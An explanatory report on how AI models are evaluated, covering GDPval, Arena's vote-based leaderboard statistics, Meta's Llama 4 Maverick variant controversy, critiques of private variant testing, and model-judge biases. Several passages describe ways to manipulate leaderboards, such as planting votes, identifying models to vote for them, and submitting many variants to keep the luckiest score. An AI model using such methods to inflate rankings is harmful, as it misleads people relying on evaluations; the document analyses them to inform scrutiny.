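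GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both measures count work that is at least as good as a human's. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are much longer, and they involve work such as 3D modeling and animation, which AI models do less well than text and spreadsheets. One project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Either score, used as a single number for how much human work AI can match, could be badly wrong for most jobs.

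Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. They don't think high scores would mean AI can replace whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. They expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. In polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, which suggests this shift hasn't gone very far yet.

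### The case for GDPval

GDPval is one of the better preference metrics. Its tasks came from people who work in the occupations being tested, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. About two thirds of the tasks required the model to use at least one file, and the work it produced included spreadsheets, slides and designs as well as text. The graders knew the occupation, spent a long time on each comparison and explained their choices.

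The rise in GDPval scores also reflects real improvement, not just graders' preference for better layouts. Scores on APEX-Agents, which checks facts, more than doubled in 2026, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8% about eight months later. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) describes separate research that found broad, steady improvement across many workplace tasks. These tests have different weaknesses, so they probably wouldn't all show gains if the models weren't getting better at useful work.

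GDPval will become less informative as scores approach 100%, though the researchers could then compare models' work with a stronger model's instead of with professionals'. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks require work from a point of view that is now in the past, such as an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web may be able to look up what happened.

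### From preferred files to automated jobs

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it called the benchmark "an early step" and warned that it didn't cover work that takes several drafts. The poster's claim was stronger, that models now "match or exceed expert-level deliverable quality in pairwise preferences". The last three words are an important qualification that people can easily drop when they repeat the claim. The GPT-6 Astra announcement described the model as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". The same page lists its scores on professional benchmarks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench.

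BusinessGhana ran the headline "OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs". GPT-5 had lost more comparisons than it won, and the comparisons were between files, not people doing jobs. The article also called GDPval's figure a "win rate", although it included ties. Arora made a similar mistake with GPT-5.2, writing that it "outperforms these industry professionals 70.9% of the time". That figure also included ties, and GPT-5.2 outperformed the professionals in about 50% of comparisons.

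AI News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 for autonomous enterprise AI work* reported the 84.9% without mentioning ties and presented it as evidence that AI could work autonomously. But a person wrote each GDPval prompt and gathered its files, and another person read the result.

The Decoder also overgeneralized from the Remote Labor Index. Its headline, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, presented a share of 240 selected projects as a share of all freelance jobs. The true share may be higher, since the index contains little of the writing and routine office work that AI does best. An accurate headline about GPT-5.5 would have been less exciting but still remarkable, since professionals judged its work at least as good as an expert's in 85% of comparisons on clearly specified computer tasks.

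## Arena's public leaderboard: what a score and a first place mean

Anyone can vote on Arena, whereas GDPval's graders were professionals who spent over an hour on each comparison. Arena ranks hundreds of chatbots by these public votes, and TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes it as the de facto public leaderboard for leading models, influencing funding, product launches and publicity.

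### From a visitor's question to a score

A visitor to Arena's Battle mode types a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or say both are bad. The site then reveals the names and draws a new pair of models for the next question. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, which excludes votes from the Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves.

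Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. It counts a tie as one win and one loss for each model, and it counts a clear choice double (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Arena also shifts every score by the same amount so that an old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, stays at 1114.

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text board, with 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1527, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon at 1512. Meta's Muse Wonder also had 1512, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1507. The board lists some models more than once, at different settings, so Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both seventh and thirteenth place.

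Figures for the site's users are less certain. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* gives 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes by June 2026. That vote count is hard to reconcile with the text board's total, or with the "more than 10 million" evaluations that Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported the same month. Sacra's count may include votes that aren't used in the rankings.

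### First place and the rank spread

Carbon's seven-point lead predicts that visitors will prefer its answers to Argon's about 51% of the time. Under the question of which model is "the best at everyday chat", Arena's summary page lists Carbon seven points above second place, without a margin of error. The full table includes margins. These are the top rows from slightly earlier in November, before Neon joined the board. Judging by the scores, the two Google models are Carbon and Argon, and Meta's is Muse Wonder.

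| Raw rank | Company | Arena score | Range | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

A model's raw rank is its position when Arena sorts the scores. Its rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. The worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose high end is above this model's low end. The leader's low end is 1516. The second model's range reaches 1527 and the third's reaches 1517, but the fourth's stops at 1513, so two models could be ahead of the leader and its worst rank is third. The best rank is one more than the number of models whose low end is above this model's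 high end. No model's low end is above the leader's high end of 1536, so the leader's best rank is first.

The leader's 4-point lead over second place is too small to show which model is better. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on that lead is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. The third model is probably behind the leader, because its 15-point deficit is larger than the corresponding margin of about 12. Its rank spread still includes first place because the rule allows for the leader being at the bottom of its range while the third model is at the top of its own, which will rarely happen.

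Arena adds an even more cautious rule, that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The eighth model in Arena's published table has a rank spread of 3 to 14, so by this rule it ties with the leader, even though the top of its score range, 1505, is 11 points below the bottom of the leader's.

Ranks also make small differences look large. The fiftieth model in the same table scores 1471, 55 points below the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would still get about 42% of the votes against the first, counting ties as half. On boards with few votes, first place can mean almost nothing. In December 2025, one such board, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), had a model from xAI in first place with 377 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 23.

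Some press coverage explains the scores well. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text board with a score of 1507, two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup from a Chinese technology site, noted that the gap was within the margin of error and that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability. By late November, newer models had passed Fable 5 and it had fallen to sixth place, though its score had dropped only three points.

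### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose visitors compare just two models and never call a tie. With *n* votes, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). A margin of one percentage point either way requires about 9,600 votes. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Arena points, the size of Carbon's lead.

The same formula gives margins close to those in Arena's table. The margin is 1.5 percentage points, or about 10 Arena points, with 4,273 votes, and 0.7 percentage points, or about 5 Arena points, with 20,779 votes. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

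But 9,600 votes aren't enough to detect a true 51% preference reliably. The measured win rate will fall below 51% about half the time, and the range around it will then include 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 260 votes, a 55% preference about 1,050 and a 51% preference about 26,300. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detection, which would need about 15,500 votes for a 51% preference. Arena doesn't need 26,300 direct comparisons between Carbon and Argon, because votes on each against shared opponents also help to compare them. It does need many votes on both, since an error in either score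 affects the gap.

Most of the comparisons Lee studied were much easier. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median preference was 82% to 18%, a gap that 26 votes would usually detect. Only six pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split. Arena therefore needs few votes to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but the models competing for first place are usually closely matched.

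Arena can't solve this problem just by changing which questions get the most votes. Lee proves that when the evidence is spread thinly across many kinds of question, no way of distributing the votes does much better than following the natural mix. Lee also warns that an inconclusive result doesn't prove two models are equal, since there may be too few votes to tell.

These are best-case numbers because they assume that votes are independent. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same question, but that check doesn't cover repeated votes by the same person. Repeated votes were a problem in the law study, and Arena encourages people to vote as often as they like.

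### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested how easily first place could change. They searched public data for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model on top, then removed those votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model.

Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to much weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved ahead of a slightly newer version, GPT-4-0125-preview. Surprising results like these have a large effect because each vote pulls on a model's score according to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.1 and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one upset cancels out nine expected wins.

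| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

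The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully designed questions are likely reasons. Lee found some support for this. When the same pairs of models appeared in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Arena as on MT-bench. But MT-bench also had only six models, and its first place may have been safer simply because the gap to second was larger. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the gap strongly affects how easily a ranking changes.

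Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, so their result does not mean that two votes decide Arena's rankings in general. Removing two votes at random would very probably have changed nothing, and no choice of two votes to remove could have put the 43rd model first. Similarly, 17 games out of almost 110,000 in the basketball data can decide which team has the highest rating, but that does not make the ratings useless.

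The two versions of GPT-4 also seem to have been almost exactly equal. In November 2026 they were still next to each other on Arena's board, both with a score of 1313 after more than 90,000 votes each. When two models are that close, a tiny part of the data will always decide which comes first. Both belonged near the top of the ranking in early 2024, but a headline calling either one the best would have had very little evidence behind it.

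Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and others in which a few hundred planted votes in a dataset of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Another study they cite found that an attacker could work out which model had written an answer and then vote for or against that model. Arena's founders co-wrote that second study, which proposed defences such as requiring users to log in and limiting how often they can vote.

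### What a tie means

Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, so each tie pulls the two models' scores closer together. This makes sense if people call a tie when two models are equally good. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that ties had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. In about 106,000 votes, ties were nearly as common between models with very different ratings as between close rivals, and were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps. The paper linked ties instead to easy and objective questions.

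If a visitor asks for the capital of Peru, a weak model and a strong one will both say Lima. The tie is little evidence of how they would compare on a difficult question, yet it narrows the gap between their scores. The evidence about which questions produce ties is limited, however, because it relies on an AI model, GPT-4.1, to rate the difficulty and objectivity of 3,000 sampled questions.

Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard that excludes ties. The leader's vote count falls from 4,273 to 3,309, so about 23% of its votes were ties. The gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, but the top eight models stay in the same order. It is no clearer which model is best, because the lead over second place shrinks from 4 points to 3 and the leader's margin of error grows from 10 to 13.

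### Length, formatting and style control

In 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high on Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, investigated whether the style of the answers explained this. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The chance that A beats B becomes:

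P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The β terms are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ measures how much that feature affects votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, it attributes that advantage to length rather than to the models' strengths.

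For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33, although the difference is also 20 tokens. If the length effect were worth 90 Arena points per unit of z (an invented figure), an answer twice as long as the other would get a 30-point advantage, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 54%.

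Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose a lot. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the then-current version of ChatGPT, and Llama came third. These models are long outdated, but Arena still uses style control.

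Li and colleagues call their analysis observational because nobody assigned the answers' lengths at random. Like the adjustment in the law study, their adjustment can count useful content as style, and it can't remove the effect of a warm tone or flattery. They proposed randomised trials to settle the question.

The two scores are useful for different purposes. The ordinary score is a better guide to which answer visitors will choose, since they see the answers with their real length and formatting. The adjusted score is more useful to a company that will set its own length and format, for example by telling the model to reply in two sentences.

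### Who votes, and what they ask

Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to visit the site, so they aren't a random sample of the public or of people who use chatbots.

Many of their questions are about computing. Arena (2026) classifies 3,086,586 votes, a third of all votes on the text board, under software and IT services. Carbon leads that category by one point. Chiang and colleagues also found film recommendations and poetry among the common topics. Huang and colleagues point out that such subjective questions may be a poor way to separate the best models.

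Arena's rankings can differ sharply from those on other tests. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 in late November, although GPT-6 Astra had tied for first in Epoch AI's October test of its own staff's work. Both results can be true because Epoch checked long pieces of work against a list of requirements, while Arena's visitors chose the chat answers they liked better.

Voters don't have to check facts, and some can do so more easily than others. A programmer can run a model's code, but people who ask about a drug's side effects often ask because they don't know them. Voters do know what they wanted better than a hired grader would, because they wrote the question.

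A single score can also hide disagreement between groups, as Petrova and colleagues found when they compared age groups. Suppose a third of the voters are programmers, who choose model A over model B 65% of the time, and the other two thirds choose B 55% of the time. A would win about 51.7% of all votes and lead by 12 points, which is more than Carbon's lead, despite losing among the non-programmers.

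### The case for Arena

Arena's fresh questions give it a major advantage over a fixed test, which becomes less useful once its questions leak into the text companies train their models on. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for a set of 128,287 Arena-style comparisons, notes that questions are almost never reused from one pair of models to another. A company can't teach its model the answers in advance, but it can still teach the model what voters like, which became an issue in the dispute over Meta's Llama 4.

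Arena is also unusually open. LMArena released the code behind its leaderboards in *Arena-Rank*, which shows how to produce a ranking from public votes in a few lines of code. Huang and colleagues could identify the two decisive votes only because Arena had published the data. But Arena releases only some of its votes, so outsiders can check the method more easily than they can check the current rankings.

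The scale of the site makes detailed comparisons possible. Separate boards cover web search, images, documents and website building, and the text board has categories for particular kinds of work. Someone choosing a model for a software team can look only at the software category, but narrower categories have fewer votes and therefore wider margins of error.

In 2026, Arena also added boards for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The boards cover task outcomes, tool use and how well users can steer the agent, and they include an Alignment Index. In October, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced a revised measure called Bash Reliability, named after a program that runs typed commands. Measures like this one cover more than which answer a visitor prefers, and could show whether popular models also complete tasks. An "alignment" score is easy to mistake for a general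 safety rating, so anyone quoting it should say what it measures.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a business that sells AI companies and other customers detailed analyses of how its users respond to models. Constantin reported in June 2026 that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch, although the CEO acknowledged that the income depends on how much customers use it. According to Sacra, the votes also help train products that choose which model handles a user's request.

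Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks. Some of them are also its backers, according to TechCrunch. TechCrunch asked the founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest, and they responded by citing what they call "structural neutrality". The site's design partly supports this, because visitors vote without knowing which company made each model, and the code that turns votes into scores is public.

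These safeguards make it hard to favour a customer when counting the votes. They do less to prevent favouritism in earlier decisions, such as how often each model appears or how many unreleased versions a company may test. Customers can also pay to learn in detail what Arena's voters like. A company could use that knowledge to build a more helpful assistant or just one that appeals to those voters, and its Arena score could rise either way.

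## Llama 4 and the testing of many private versions

An Arena score applies only to the exact version of a model that visitors voted on. In April 2025, Meta announced a near-top score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not use. The dispute that followed also revealed how many unreleased versions some companies tested on Arena before choosing one.

### From second place to thirty-second

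Meta released Maverick on April 5, 2025, as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's performance for its cost and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The announcement didn't explain how this version differed from the downloadable one. Researchers later found that the small print of Meta's documentation described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

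Arena responded within three days. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025). Arena published records of more than 2,000 battles, promised to test the downloadable version and said it would change its rules. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Despite its headline, The Verge's article noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules.

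The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version was in 32nd place on the board by April 12. It ranked below several models that had been available for months, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop of thirty places may sound worse than it was, because the gaps between scores were often marginal, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time on its index of AI capabilities. Maverick was a respectable model, but its users could learn very little from the 1417 score. Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

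Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied. In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Al-Dahle's denial and LeCun's account can both be true, since a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

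### How the two versions' answers differed

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the Arena and released versions of Llama 4 by having an AI model pick which of two answers showed more of a given trait. The Arena version was wordier, used more bold text, sounded more enthusiastic and complimented the user more.

They also measured which traits Arena's voters tend to reward. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means a trait doesn't help predict which answer wins. Structured formatting scored highest, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. If one answer in every pair were clearly wordier, 0.16 would mean voters chose it 58% of the time. Factual correctness, as judged by the AI model, came third at 0.11. Conciseness scored −0.09, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05.

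So the Arena version had more of the features that voters reward, although the evidence for this is only correlational. Arena's style control can adjust for length and bold text, but not for compliments. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a journalist who read the published battles was baffled that voters kept preferring long-winded and often wrong answers. This is one reader's impression and isn't backed by a count of the errors.

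The problem was that Meta used the Arena version's score to promote a different version of Llama 4. Tuning a chatbot to be pleasant to talk to is fine, and some users would probably have liked the Arena version better.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Choosing among many versions can inflate a score even if the company releases exactly what it tested. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1400. Votes are limited, so each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One version might get 1391 and another 1408. The company then releases the highest-scoring version and announces its measured score.

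The chance that all ten errors are negative is 1 in 1,024, so the winning score is almost certainly too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The company can therefore expect to announce a score of about 1415, 15 points too high, even though the votes were honest and Arena counted them correctly.

Judging by the margins on Arena's November 2026 board, a version needs about 1,000 votes for an error of 10 points and about 3,000 votes for an error of 6 points.

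| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess with an error of 10 points | Expected excess with an error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 27 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 22 | 13 |

Testing more versions increases the excess slowly. New votes reduce it, because they weren't part of the lucky result that got the version chosen. If the winner had 1,000 votes when the company chose it and then receives 9,000 more, the excess in the combined score falls from 15 points to about 1.5. If Arena discards the earlier votes, the excess disappears at once.

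But a company's versions usually aren't equally good. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average version. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and the other 7 are luck, which fresh votes will remove. Much of the argument between Arena and its critics is about whether the remaining 27 points are a problem.

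### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks after the Maverick episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critique of Arena that drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main board and Google had tested 10. Including Arena's board for questions about images, Meta's total was 43. They found no private versions from academic labs.

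Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their interpretations, but much of their evidence is public. Arena also confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other companies, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

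#### How much can a company gain?

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena without saying that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was just noise. A gap this large between identical models should occur about a quarter of the time. But a company can use this noise to raise its score by submitting several copies and keeping the best result.

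They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

The paper's most striking claim came from a simulation. According to its summary of findings, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by only about 50. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena correctly objected that the result depended entirely on how widely the researchers had assumed the versions' scores would vary. Ten versions produce a 100-point gain only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is six times the random error in the scores of the two identical copies.

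Arena ran its own simulation, using real votes and identical versions, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 points in the table above. Arena is therefore right about how many points luck can add and about the gain fading as fresh votes arrive. But its simulation leaves out real differences between versions, because Arena considers helping companies find their best version part of a benchmark's job.

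An 11-point lead predicts only a 51.6% win rate, but it is larger than the gap between the top two models in November 2026. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated what happens when a company submits an extra copy of a model. The gain in rank was much smaller on the text board than on some others, and it was largest where many models had nearly the same score. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) also found that strategic submissions could change rankings, but predicts that rankings on larger boards will be harder to change.

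In its first reply to the critique, Arena said it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed because a company could still test dozens of versions and release only the one voters liked best. The reply was also hard to reconcile with Arena's rankings that same month, when a version Meta had not released was in second place.

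#### Who could test, and who got the data?

Singh and colleagues described private testing as a privilege for a few preferred companies. Arena answered that any company could test as many versions as it liked if Arena had the capacity, and that large labs submit more models because they build more. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, so the practice was not secret. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. A small lab may not have known to ask. It is still unclear whether Arena ever refused a request to test several versions.

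The disagreement about data is mostly about what counts as an open model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena battle data and Google 19.2%, while fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, but its figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which the paper counted separately at 29.7%. The paper's two figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

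They do disagree about whether the distribution was fair. At its peak, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more. That is sensible for a website, but it also gives the companies with the most popular models the most information about what visitors ask.

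Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had officially retired only 47. The share was a little higher among open models (88 to 89%) than among proprietary ones (80%). Their absence matters because visitors' questions change over time, and a model that no longer appears can't win votes on the new ones. Arena agreed to publish a list of retired models.

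#### Training on voters' questions

Data from Arena would be valuable to a company if it helped train a model that voters like. To test whether it does, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They had GPT-4o judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

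| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a gain of "up to 112%", because 49.9 is 2.12 times 23.5. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That is good evidence that the two rankings agree for models in general, but the correlation could be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena's questions. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model on Arena, but it doesn't show by how much.

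Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to do well on Arena without improving in general. The Arena data may instead have taught the model to write more helpful answers to open-ended questions, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. A better test would have people judge the three versions' answers to questions from users of a different product.

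Questions on Arena also repeat more often than the site's reputation for fresh questions suggests. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena limits how many votes on its most common questions count towards the rankings. It strengthened this filter in July 2025, when it was removing about 10% of all votes, according to Arena's changelog. The filter reduces the benefit of memorising popular questions, but a company can still learn what kind of answer voters like.

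According to The Decoder, Arena responded to the critique by saying it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help companies build models that suit millions of people's preferences. This defence is reasonable when people like an answer because it is useful, but much weaker when they like it because it is long or complimentary, and votes don't record why people liked an answer.

The same article in The Decoder overstated the critique. It attributed the 100-point gain to "controlled experiments", but that figure came from the simulation. The experiments on the real site had produced gaps of 17 and 38 points. A caption also said Google and OpenAI had 61.4% of the data, which was the share of all proprietary companies combined. Google and OpenAI together had about 40%.

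### What Arena requires now

Arena changed its rules in stages. LMArena (2025) said in May that every company could test several versions before release. If a company had tested more than ten at once, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. A company that tested exactly ten, as in the example above, would have avoided the label. In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader "preliminary" label for any model that a company had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena did not specify how many.

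Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, contains the rule that most directly addresses the Maverick problem. A company can have a model listed up to two weeks before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These requirements remain in Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

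Arena still lets companies test several private versions and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and setting a limit, such as three versions at a time. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model showing how many versions the company had tried and how they scored. The current rules require none of this. In them, Arena also promises to release only "a fraction of the data", whereas in the May 2025 rules it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

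It is hard to tell whether companies have complied in later launches. Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, mentions no model that Arena removed because the released version differed from the tested one. But Arena lists retired models separately, and the changelog doesn't describe how Arena checks a company's written confirmation. The changelog does include some related corrections. In December 2025, Arena renamed Grok 4 Fast to "grok-4-fast-chat" to show more clearly which version it had tested. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from July 1 onwards, but gave no reason.

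Outsiders can put questions from Arena's published battles to the released model and compare its answers with the published ones. Interconnects' *Llama 4* describes how many people noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere. A version that was only slightly friendlier than the released model might go unnoticed.

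## When another AI model is the judge

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Grading one model on GDPval took about a working year of professionals' time. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, an AI model that reads two answers and chooses between them, a method also called LLM-as-judge. The law study did this for newer models. A model judge can rank models quite accurately even when it misjudges many individual answers.

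### How a model judge works

The evaluator sends the judge a prompt containing the question, two answers and an instruction. The wording of the instruction can affect the judge's choice, as it can with people. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) asked their judges "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly?" The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks which of two submissions better responds to the task, and this wording leaves more room for taste.

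The evaluator also has to decide which answer the judge reads first. Suppose a judge clearly prefers model A's answer in 45% of comparisons and model B's in 25%, and picks whichever it reads first in the other 30%. If A's answer always comes first, A wins 75%. A careful evaluator runs each comparison twice, once in each order, and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. A then wins 45% and ties 30%, which makes 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Randomizing the order also gives A about 60%, with half as many runs, but the evaluator can't tell which verdicts depended on the order.

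The evaluator then calculates win rates or Bradley-Terry scores exactly as with human votes. To check the judge, researchers have it vote on pairs that people have already judged, then compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), which made the method popular, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 81% between two humans.

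### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model did so only 24% of the time. Those models are outdated, but the problem may persist. In one of Remeli and Hardt's experiments, OpenAI's o3 compared answers that were both right or both wrong, and it chose the one labelled A 65% of the time. If A came first and the labels were assigned at random, a judge without position bias would have chosen A about 50% of the time, so position added 15 percentage points.

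Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. Length can sway a model judge, as can the superficial features that Tripathi and colleagues tested. The clearest measurement of this bias comes from AlpacaEval, described below.

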